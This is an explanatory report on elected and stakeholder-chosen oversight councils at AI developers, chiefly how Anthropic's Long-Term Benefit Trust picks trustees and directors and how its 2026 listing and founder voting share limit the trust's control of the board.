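# Elected and stakeholder-chosen oversight councils in AI companies and foundations

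## What is an oversight council, and who can choose its members?

An oversight council is a body that sits above or beside an organisation's management, has some say over what it does, and has members who are not chosen by ordinary shareholders alone. Some councils appoint a company's directors, while others can block decisions, review them afterwards, or only give advice. The two best-known examples in artificial intelligence are the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation. The trust elects most of the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The foundation is a nonprofit that appoints the directors of the company behind ChatGPT. Software foundations, cryptocurrency projects and social media companies have similar bodies.

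Developing AI takes a great deal of investors' money, and investors' desire for a return may one day conflict with caution. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, say Anthropic's founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful and saw few laws or norms restraining AI companies from outside. The founders therefore built a restraint into the company's own legal structure. Whether such a restraint holds depends on company law.

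### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law matters most here. Its central rule is that the board, not the shareholders, runs the company. Every other American state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law-school teaching texts.

Shareholders normally meet once a year to elect directors, as the Delaware Code requires. The directors form the board, which sets strategy and hires and fires the executives, including the chief executive. Shareholders cannot give the chief executive orders, but they can change the board. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without a reason. Anyone who wants to replace the chief executive therefore needs control of the board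 or enough votes to change it.

Directors also owe legal duties, and *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, describes two of them. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves. The duty of care requires them to read the important information critically before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith. The rule lets a board be cautious about a dangerous product about as freely as it lets the board press ahead with one. In an ordinary company, though, directors must ultimately serve the stockholders' interests.

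Two provisions of the same Delaware statute make oversight councils possible. A company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, can give some of the board's powers to other people. It can also create a special class of shares whose holders elect their own directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. The company does not have to give these shares to investors.

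### Four ways to change the chain

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, but no court ruled on its directors' duties until 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A company had raised money on terms that would increase the investors' stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value for stockholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance all three interests, and dismissed the claims.

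That gives directors more freedom to be careful, but it gives the public very little. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the balancing rule creates no duty to the outsiders whose interests the directors weigh. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce it, though in a listed company $2 million worth is enough if that is less. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion and that a suit would have needed holders of roughly $10 billion in shares. Being a public benefit corporation does not by itself change who elects the directors or create an oversight council.

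Nonprofit control changes who elects a company's directors. The company may still sell shares, but a nonprofit, which has no owners, keeps the right to appoint the directors. The OpenAI Foundation holds about a quarter of the for-profit company's stock but can appoint and replace all of its directors. Anyone trying to find out who is in charge must therefore also find out who picks the nonprofit's own directors.

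In a trust, a few trustees hold property under written instructions, usually for named beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", which serves an aim and has no particular beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. Morley and colleagues explain that in Anthropic's purpose trust, the company and groups of long-standing stockholders have that right. The trust's property is a special class of shares with the right to elect directors.

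A membership foundation has no shareholders. Organisations join, usually for a fee, and the members fill the board. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), for example, is a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software. Each of the AAIF's eight "platinum" members pays $350,000 and gets a guaranteed board seat. "Gold" members pay $200,000 and can only nominate someone for election to a shared seat.

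British law has a similar form, the company limited by guarantee, which has a board and members but no shares. In 2023 Adrian Tate, who runs such a company, and Christian Stadler proposed it for AI developers in an essay for Warwick Business School. They argued that a company without shareholders is harder to manipulate directly, since members' powers are weaker and more thinly spread. That seems right only if membership is hard to buy. If a fee brings a board seat, people with money can buy influence by becoming members. Tate and Stadler partly anticipate this, and suggest admitting people with a record in governance or community work.

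### Eight routes to a seat

In this report, an oversight council is any body outside management that can appoint directors, or block, review or advise on decisions, and whose members are not chosen by ordinary shareholders alone. This includes a panel of outside professors invited by the chief executive, even if it can only advise, but not a risk committee of directors elected by shareholders, however strict it is.

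| Route to a seat | Who does the choosing | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder vote | Owners, usually with one vote per share | Ordinary company boards; some seats on mixed boards |
| Appointment by a nonprofit | The nonprofit's directors | OpenAI's for-profit company |
| Choice by sitting members | The body itself, which lawyers call self-perpetuating | Anthropic's trust, after its first trustees |
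| Seats for member organisations | The organisations that pay to join | AAIF and other software foundations |
| Token vote | Holders of a cryptocurrency, usually with one vote per unit | Some blockchain projects |
| Employee vote | The staff | Company boards in Germany and several other countries |
| Lottery | Chance, from a list of eligible people | Juries and citizens' assemblies |
| Appointment by management | The chief executive, or the company's own board | Many corporate advisory panels |

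Real bodies combine these methods, and the mixture often changes after the first members are chosen. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) separates choosing the initial members from choosing later ones. The directors of Axon, which makes Tasers, appointed the first members of its ethics board. Meta used a special formation committee for its Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram, and a committee of that board now selects new members. The choice of first members matters a great deal. In 2019, Google appointed two controversial people to an advisory council, staff petitioned to remove them, and the company closed the council a week after announcing it.

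Schuett and colleagues think a council is more independent if its members choose their own successors, because otherwise the company can steer it over time. This is probably the best argument for self-perpetuating councils. But such a council is also independent of everyone else, so if the first members share a blind spot, no one outside can vote to correct it.

The best-known AI oversight bodies are not elected by the people they are meant to protect. Anthropic's trust exists for the long-term benefit of humanity, but the company chose its first trustees and sitting trustees choose the rest. OpenAI's stated mission is that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, but neither users, employees nor the public vote for the Foundation's directors. Anyone may suggest a name for Meta's Oversight Board, but a committee of the board selects the members. The lack of a voter list for all of humanity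 is a practical excuse, but companies do have lists of their staff and registered users, and the large AI companies have not let those groups vote either.

### Three questions to ask of any council

Names and mission statements are poor guides to what a council can do. Three questions do better:

1. Who picks the members?
2. What can the members make the organisation do?
3. Who can remove the members, or dissolve the body?

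*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) judges that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. It treats a power to stop something as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. A company can sign a contract that makes an outside council's decisions binding, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of breaking it is liability under that contract. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board, Meta's, with power to bind its company. The others had to rely on publicity or the threat of resigning.

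A council that can choose a company's directors cannot necessarily make the company's decisions. Anthropic's trust, for instance, can elect and remove most of the directors but, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a council member require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the council's code of conduct, and that members never be removed over the substance of a decision. These protections hardly matter if the council is an internal committee, since senior management or the directors can disband it whenever they like.

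Fernhill, an invented example, is a public benefit corporation that trains AI models. It has seven directors and a five-member Public Interest Council. The chief executive picked the council's first members, and sitting members pick their successors. The council holds a special share that lets it elect three of the seven directors, and it can delay the release of a new model by 30 days. Founders own 45% of the ordinary shares, a cloud-computing company owns 31%, and staff and small investors own the other 24%. Fernhill's certificate of incorporation lets holders of 75% of the ordinary shares cancel the special share.

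The council formally chooses its own members, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, picked every one of them, and this influence will fade only slowly.

The council can make Fernhill wait a month, but it cannot make the company drop a model. It also cannot replace the chief executive, because it chooses only three of the seven directors and they need a fourth vote. However, Delaware's default rule requires only a majority of the directors present if a majority of the board attends, so three votes would be enough at a meeting of five. With one more seat, the council could choose a board majority, and the chief executive would have to take its views seriously all year.

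Shareholders cannot vote out the council's three directors without cause, but a 75% vote can cancel the special share. The founders and the cloud company, who both want a faster release, together own 76%, so they can end the council's power over the board without anyone else's support. How well a supermajority protects the council therefore depends on who owns the shares. At a threshold of 85%, the two would also need the holders of another 9%, which means persuading a good part of the staff and small investors.

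### How common are they?

The best available count comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the 12 companies that had published a safety framework after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. A safety framework is a company's own statement of how it will identify and handle catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The researchers gave credit only for what the framework itself contained.

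The assessment found board-level risk oversight at three of twelve companies. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%, and Anthropic scored 25%. That count is generous, because Anthropic's board received safety reports and approved the policy but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. On a separate criterion, an oversight body outside the board of directors, only Anthropic scored well, with 75% for its trust. Google DeepMind scored 10% for a vague reference to corporate governance bodies, and the other ten scored zero.

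These criteria differ slightly from the definition of an oversight council used here. OpenAI is among the ten that scored zero for a separate body, although a nonprofit appoints its whole board. Stelling and colleagues credited OpenAI's safety committee under board oversight instead. Meta also scored zero because its Oversight Board deals with social media posts, not the safety of AI models. Counting the OpenAI Foundation, at least two of the 12 had a council with some authority over AI development, which is still few.

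Published frameworks are also weak evidence of what happens inside a company. A score of 90% means that the document covers the subject thoroughly, not that the committee would stand up to a determined chief executive. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present and could not judge their quality. Companies may also do more or less than they publish. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the usual published report on the model, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils, but a later version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The company lost marks for this, but an outsider could not tell whether the councils had changed.

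The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, since six companies that promised frameworks in Seoul never published them, and Alibaba and DeepSeek neither promised nor published one. The scores are also dated. They reflect Anthropic's May 2025 policy, while KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, describes a safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board.

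Regulation may lead more AI companies to set up formal risk oversight without creating councils. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to assign oversight of systemic risk either to a committee of the board or to independent bodies "such as councils or boards". A company can therefore meet this provision with a committee of directors elected by shareholders.

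## How are the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chosen, and what do they control?

Anthropic's board has a committee of directors for safety and risk, which is nearly all the EU code calls for. Less commonly, Anthropic also has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that picks most of the board. The Trust has a few trustees, one share of stock and the right to fill certain board seats, but it does not run anything. Its power therefore depends on who the trustees are and how many seats they can fill without anyone else's agreement.

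### A stockholder that cannot profit

Anthropic begins its argument for the trust with externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people who had no part in it. The general public cannot bargain with a company the way customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic suggested in its announcement of the trust that AI may create larger externalities than anything before it, from great gains in health to fundamental threats to humanity.

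Being a public benefit corporation does not solve this, because it gives the public no power over Anthropic's directors. Directors also often receive part of their pay in stock, which inclines them to side with stockholders. Anthropic therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder, which votes for directors but gains nothing when the share price rises.

Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first large investment round in 2021, around the time the company was founded. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to look for weaknesses in the legal design and for people to serve. After its Series C investment round, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds.

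The trust is a Delaware purpose trust. Its purpose mirrors the company's, so the trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances profit against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Morley and colleagues explain that five voting trustees make the decisions. An administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution, has the narrow job of keeping the arrangement under Delaware's law and courts.

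The trust's Class T stock once carried a very small financial claim, but it now has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. The trust used to own 1,000 Class T shares. An amendment in September 2026 merged them into one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post based on the company's charter. The merger did not change the trust's power, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class regardless of the number of shares.

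Trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic. This rule most clearly separates them from ordinary directors and investors, and it matters more now that the company's stock trades publicly and is worth over a trillion dollars. A trustee with even a modest holding could lose a lot of money by supporting a director who wanted to delay a product.

### Sitting trustees choose new ones, after consulting the company

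Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors. However, Morley and colleagues say that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views.

The trustees must consult before they appoint someone, but they can ignore the advice they receive. The chief executive still learns who is under consideration and can object before they decide, and outsiders cannot know whether he has. When Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, became a trustee, Anthropic published a statement in which he mentioned earlier conversations with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, and the trust's team. Candidates have good reason to examine a company before joining its trust, but these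 conversations mean that at least one trustee had already spoken with the executives whose board the trust would help choose.

Trustees serve renewable one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present the short term as a form of accountability, because trustees must regularly face the judgement of their peers. It can also weaken trustees' independence, because colleagues can drop an awkward trustee within a year as easily as an idle one. Two of the founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, served from 2023 until January 2026, so their colleagues must have re-elected them, probably twice.

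Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic and lawyers it hired. In early October 2026 the trust agreement was not public, and loops noted that it could contain further rules about choosing trustees. The charter also mentions a "Voting Agreement", which was not public either. The trust seems to be a party to that agreement, which could in theory require it to appoint directors in a particular way, though there is no evidence that it does. The trust exists to reassure the public, and publishing its rules would help it do that.

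### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | In late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | Left |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | Left in January 2026 |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | Left |
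| Zachary Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | Left in January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | 2025 | Trustee |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | Almost certainly left |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Trustee |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist and former dean of science at Harvard | October 2026 | Trustee |

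Cuéllar was apparently no longer a trustee by October. In July, Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which relays a Bloomberg report, said that Bernanke was joining Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar and that a fifth trustee would follow. In October, UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays Fortune, said that Stubbs was filling one of two vacancies and named the other trustees as Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. Those four trustees and the remaining vacancy account for all five seats.

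A shorter report from CNA also omits Cuéllar, but it omits Shah too, so it is weak evidence that Cuéllar left. The vacancy count is better evidence, and it puts the departure between July and October 2026. Neither October report mentions a resignation or a reason for one. Anthropic (2026) said in January that Cuéllar would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford to lead two programmes, so the job change may explain the departure, but that is a guess.

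The trust has been small. After Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, it apparently had three members until Bernanke arrived. Those three made the appointment in April that gave the trust's directors a majority on Anthropic's board. Anthropic still said in its revised prospectus that it intended the trust to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Stubbs' appointment brought the number to four.

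The influence of the first appointments can fade quickly in a body whose members choose their successors. Anthropic's board picked the five founding trustees, and about three years later only Shah remains.

### What the new trustees know

Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, was the only founding trustee who worked full time on AI safety. Two of the others ran health and development organisations. Robinson's charity was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and took up AI risk early. Matheny ran a research organisation with a long history in defence policy. The four trustees in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Anthropic's prospectus still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields, but none of the four has made a career of it.

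After a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The word "continues" is fair, since even earlier only one trustee in five was an AI safety specialist.

Anthropic and its trustees defend the change by arguing that powerful AI will affect much more than technology. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that AI was becoming a defining factor in competition between states and that the trust needed leaders who understood this. Dario Amodei made a similar case for Fontaine, and Daniela Amodei said Bernanke would help the company anticipate AI's effects on jobs and economies. These statements come from appointment announcements, where people don't express doubts, but the argument is serious, because AI safety researchers have no special authority on what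 to do if AI disrupts the labour market or starts an arms race.

The disagreement is about what the trust is for. When Anthropic created it, the company said it expected the trust to deal mainly with extreme events. For example, the trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against hostile governments. Fontaine's experience is relevant to security, but nobody on the trust has spent a career studying whether models are dangerous. Stubbs does have long experience of judging scientific evidence, and has written about how AI models can give different answers to the same question, which makes research that uses them hard to reproduce.

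How much this matters depends on which of the trust's jobs we consider. Choosing directors mostly requires judging people, and a trustee with an established reputation and no need of Anthropic's favour may do that better than a young researcher whose field depends on the large AI companies for jobs and access. A former head of the Federal Reserve is also hard to intimidate. But when the trust advises the company on risk and executives say that a model's test results are acceptable, at least one trustee needs to be able to tell whether they are right, or at least know whom to ask.

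The trust has also favored experience in running large institutions when choosing directors. Vas Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix. The trust very probably also chose Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, though loops had to work this out by elimination because the information was not in the announcement. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Drug development is reasonable training for that work, because a drug company must show a regulator that a product is safe before selling it. But the committee, like the trust, has no specialist in AI.

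### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic had five directors in 2023, and its plan let the trust elect one of them at first, then two, then three. Each step was to come after a set time or once the company had raised a set amount of money, and the trust was to have a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic said it phased in the seats because it wanted time to correct an experimental design. It also thought that young companies work best with few people to consult, while older companies affect more people and need more checks.

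The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Narasimhan, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. The four were Narasimhan, Hastings, Liddell and Jay Kreps. Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The seventh director, Yasmin Razavi, held a seat belonging to investors with preferred stock, which usually carries extra financial protections. Anthropic had created an investors' seat at the same time as the trust's stock, to balance it.

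The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so if the two groups had disagreed, he could have voted as a director and then decided the matter.

The seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops urged the trust to fill it. No investor or founder had taken the majority away, and the trust could have restored it with one appointment, but for nearly five months it did not. The trustees may have been slow because they were careful to find the right person, and until July there were only three of them to search. Even so, a majority of one is lost with the first resignation, and the trust goes without it until it appoints a replacement, which can take months.

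### The seventh seat

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the listing changed who fills the board. Most reports of the change make the trust sound no weaker. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), for example, reports that the trust's one share can elect four of the seven directors, the same right it had before.

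*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, reports that the trust elects three directors by itself and other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the story says the founders will probably control.

| Who fills the seat | Early October 2026 | After the listing |
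|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 (one vacant) | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Common stockholders | 2 | 3, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |
| Preferred stockholders | 1 | 0 |

Investors therefore lost their exclusive seat. The founders' special share gives them a majority of the votes for all three stockholder seats. The trust still nominates four directors but can freely choose only three of the seven, or 43% of the board. Under the original plan, it would have filled three of five seats, or 60%.

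The consent requirement also explains why the two accounts differ. Anthropic's prospectus says that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who together form a majority of the board. Four of seven is a majority, so there must be four Class T directors, including the one who needs the committee's consent. That director is the exception that "generally" allows for. The Tech Portal counted seats by their label, and the Associated Press counted them by who has to agree. Both counts are correct, but only the Associated Press count shows what the trust can do by itself.

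Suppose the board is voting on whether to hold back a new model, with the three directors elected by the trust in favor and the three elected by stockholders against. If the trust could choose the seventh director freely, it would probably win four to three. But the committee must approve the choice and is unlikely to approve someone it expects to side against the founders, so the deciding vote will probably belong to someone both sides find tolerable.

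If the trust and the committee cannot agree on anyone, the seat may stay empty and the vote is three to three. A motion to delay the model's release then fails for lack of a majority, so the company releases the model unless management decides to wait. If the chief executive's power to break ties survived the listing, the stockholders' side wins. An empty seat also hurts the founders, because the board must approve some things they may want, such as a merger. But on most safety questions, the danger is that the company will carry on as it is, and a deadlocked board cannot stop it.

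Dismissing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would also take four votes on the new board if all seven directors attended. The trust can be sure of three at most. This puts it in the position of the invented Fernhill council, except that it also has a say in who casts the fourth vote. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

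The trust also can't get a fourth vote by replacing the seventh director on its own, because it can remove its own three directors at will but needs the committee's agreement to remove the seventh. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority." The trustees could try to get the committee's membership changed, since a board normally appoints its own committees. But that would also take four votes, and the most likely fourth vote belongs to the director whom the committee approved.

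Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one holder has most of the voting power for directors. Reuters reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the nominating committee. The trust's control of the board therefore legally allows a founder to help decide who fills the trust's fourth seat.

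There is a reasonable case for a shared seat. Two sides in a dispute often choose a neutral arbitrator together, and without a shared seat, four people with no money at stake might be able to take over a company that millions of savers partly own. A seventh director whom both sides trust could also make a rash dismissal less likely. But an arbitrator stays neutral only if both sides are equally able to wait, and the trust has more to lose from an empty seat. On the available evidence, the trust strongly influences the board but does not control it.

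Reuters reports that once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third will come up for election each year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. That may be right, because the founders would no longer have a majority in stockholder votes, but the slower elections would also make a new board majority take longer to build.

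### Notice, information and advice

Besides electing directors, the trust has the right to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Two examples from the charter are the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Either could give control of the technology to someone who has made no promises about how to use it.

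Notice gives the trustees time to question the executives, tell the directors what they think, and replace any of their three directors who seem unwilling to ask hard questions, but it does not let them forbid anything. Directors must use their own judgement, so the trustees cannot instruct them to vote no. Even if the trustees persuaded all three, the proposal could still pass by four votes to three. The notice right was more useful when the trust filled four seats freely, because it would then have given the trustees time to assemble a majority.

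Under an agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees can also request, without waiting for notice, any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. "Resources" might include expert help, which could ease the lack of AI specialists, although it would come from the company under scrutiny. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information, or when the effort would clearly be unreasonable and far greater than any benefit to the trust. The exception for customers is understandable but could matter, because customers may be responsible for some of the most worrying uses of a model.

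Finally, the trust advises the board and the company's leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks, according to Anthropic's announcements in 2025 and 2026. CNA describes this as advice on major decisions. The company does not expect the trust to interfere in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the prospectus, reports that the prospectus goes further and gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees do not decide which requests Claude refuses or when a new version is ready.

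Executives can ignore the trustees' advice, but they have some reason to listen because the trustees fill three board seats and nominate a candidate for a fourth. Both the advice and the company's response are private. If the trustees warned against a release and the company went ahead, the public would probably learn of it only if a trustee resigned and explained why.

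## Who can overrule Anthropic's trust, and what has it done so far?

Executives must accept the directors the trustees choose, though they can ignore the trustees' advice. Overriding the choice of directors would require weakening the trust. Anthropic included a way to do this from the start, and the 2026 listing changed who is best placed to use it.

### The override

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected most changes to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. Because the design was an experiment, Anthropic also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained board seats, since Anthropic would by then have more experience with the design and more would be at stake.

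The announcement did not give the size of the supermajority, and in 2024 critics in the AI safety community argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had just raised billions of dollars, mostly from Amazon and Google. If a few large shareholders could reach the threshold together, the trust would keep its power only as long as it did not annoy them. Even if they never used the override, trustees who knew about it might avoid opposing them.

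After the thresholds became known, it was still unclear who owned how much voting stock. The listing removed part of that worry. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

In the charter in force in early October 2026, loops found nothing that let other stockholders override the trust. Stockholders could turn Class T stock into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Delaware law gives similar protection by default, because a charter amendment that harms one class's special rights normally needs a separate vote of that class, and the trust is the only holder of Class T. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which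 binds the trustees, and presumed that the agreement let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

The agreement was still secret on 22 October, when the Swiss magazine Bilanz published a Wall Street Journal article in German, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which called the trust opaque and complained that its rules were undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic published its prospectus with 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement and the founders' agreement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The redactions Rijo describes are in the commercial contracts and hide details such as chip prices. The Journal's complaint about secret rules was therefore fair but soon out of date, although the trustees' discussions are still private.

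### Who can take the trustees to court

The company and groups of long-standing stockholders can ask a court to make the trustees follow the trust agreement. This power is much narrower than the override, since a court should not step in merely because investors dislike a director the trust has chosen.

The people who can sue have little reason to do so if the trustees do too little. The company might go to court if a trustee secretly bought Anthropic stock, or if the trustees tried to run the business. But neither the company nor its investors would lose anything if the trustees approved whatever management wanted, and the public, whom the trust is meant to benefit, cannot sue.

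The listing made it easier for stockholders to sue the directors over their duty to balance profit against other interests. Stockholders of an unlisted company need 2% of the shares to sue, which would be $40 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Now $2 million worth of shares is enough, so many more investment funds qualify. But a fund is at least as likely to argue that the directors gave up too much profit as too little, and the directors chosen by the trust would have to defend themselves like any others.

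### One share with 50.1% of the votes

The founders' power comes from Class F, a single share held by the Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the share carries 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of every director outside Class T. It has no economic rights.

Founder control was added to the prospectus late. The first of the seven drafts had no founder share and left control with the trust, according to the Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of the drafts.

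The F share carries a fixed 50.1% of the votes. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each and together make up the other 49.9%. If Anthropic issues more Class A shares, the F share's number of votes rises to keep its percentage the same. The founders would therefore win even if every Class A holder voted against them.

In practice the margin is larger, because the founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express reports that these shares give each founder 1.6% of the total votes after the listing. Together the seven founders have about 11%, or about 61% with the F share.

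The founders decide by majority how to use the F share, and Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore has the same say as the others, and he and his sister Daniela need two more founders for a majority. Any four of the seven founders can outvote everyone else. Each founder owns about 32 of every 1,000 Class A votes, so even if the other three founders and all the public shareholders opposed them, the four would win by about 1,132 to 872.

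If the founders cannot reach a majority, the F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders back a proposal by 60% to 40%, so does the F share, and the proposal passes by that margin. The Legal 500's lawyer admired the idea of making the public the tie-breaker and had not thought of it before. The rule may seldom matter while there are seven founders, because seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority unless someone abstains, but six founders could split evenly.

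The share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg reports that it lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep control. The rule now spreads power among seven people, but if only three founders remained, two of them would be a majority and could direct more than half of the company's votes.

### What the founders would need to override the trust

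The F share cannot elect the trust's directors, but it might count towards a vote to change the trust. The table shows what proportion of the other stockholders' votes the founders would need at three thresholds. The thresholds are examples, not Anthropic's actual rule. The calculations assume that the founders act together and that the threshold applies to all votes, including those not cast.

| Threshold | If the F share counts | If only Class A shares count |
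|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 14% of other holders' votes | 57% |
| 75% | 35% | 68% |
| 85% | 61% | 81% |

If the F share counts, no one can override the trust without the founders, because the other stockholders have only about 39% of the votes. The founders might need the support of only a modest number of investors to override it. In 2024, critics feared instead that investors would remove the trust.

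If only Class A shares count, the trust is safer, and the founders could block a vote that needs 85% approval by themselves because they own about 22% of that class. It would be even harder to win separate majorities of several classes, which the charter required for converting Class T stock. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes changing the structure as very difficult because it needs substantial agreement from several parties.

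### Can founders and employees overrule the trust together?

Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic says only that these shares vote on "certain limited matters" and have no economic rights. Popular AI calls those matters "specified protections". In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that employees' votes would break ties on some corporate issues. Rijo reports that employees who leave for a competitor lose the shares.

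After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The other descriptions fit this reading. The trust's powers are an obvious thing for "specified protections" to cover, and a tie-breaker would be useful if the founders and the trust disagreed. But none of the descriptions confirms it, because none lists the matters on which Class E votes or gives the majority the founders would need. Requiring a simple majority of staff would protect the trust much less than requiring 85%.

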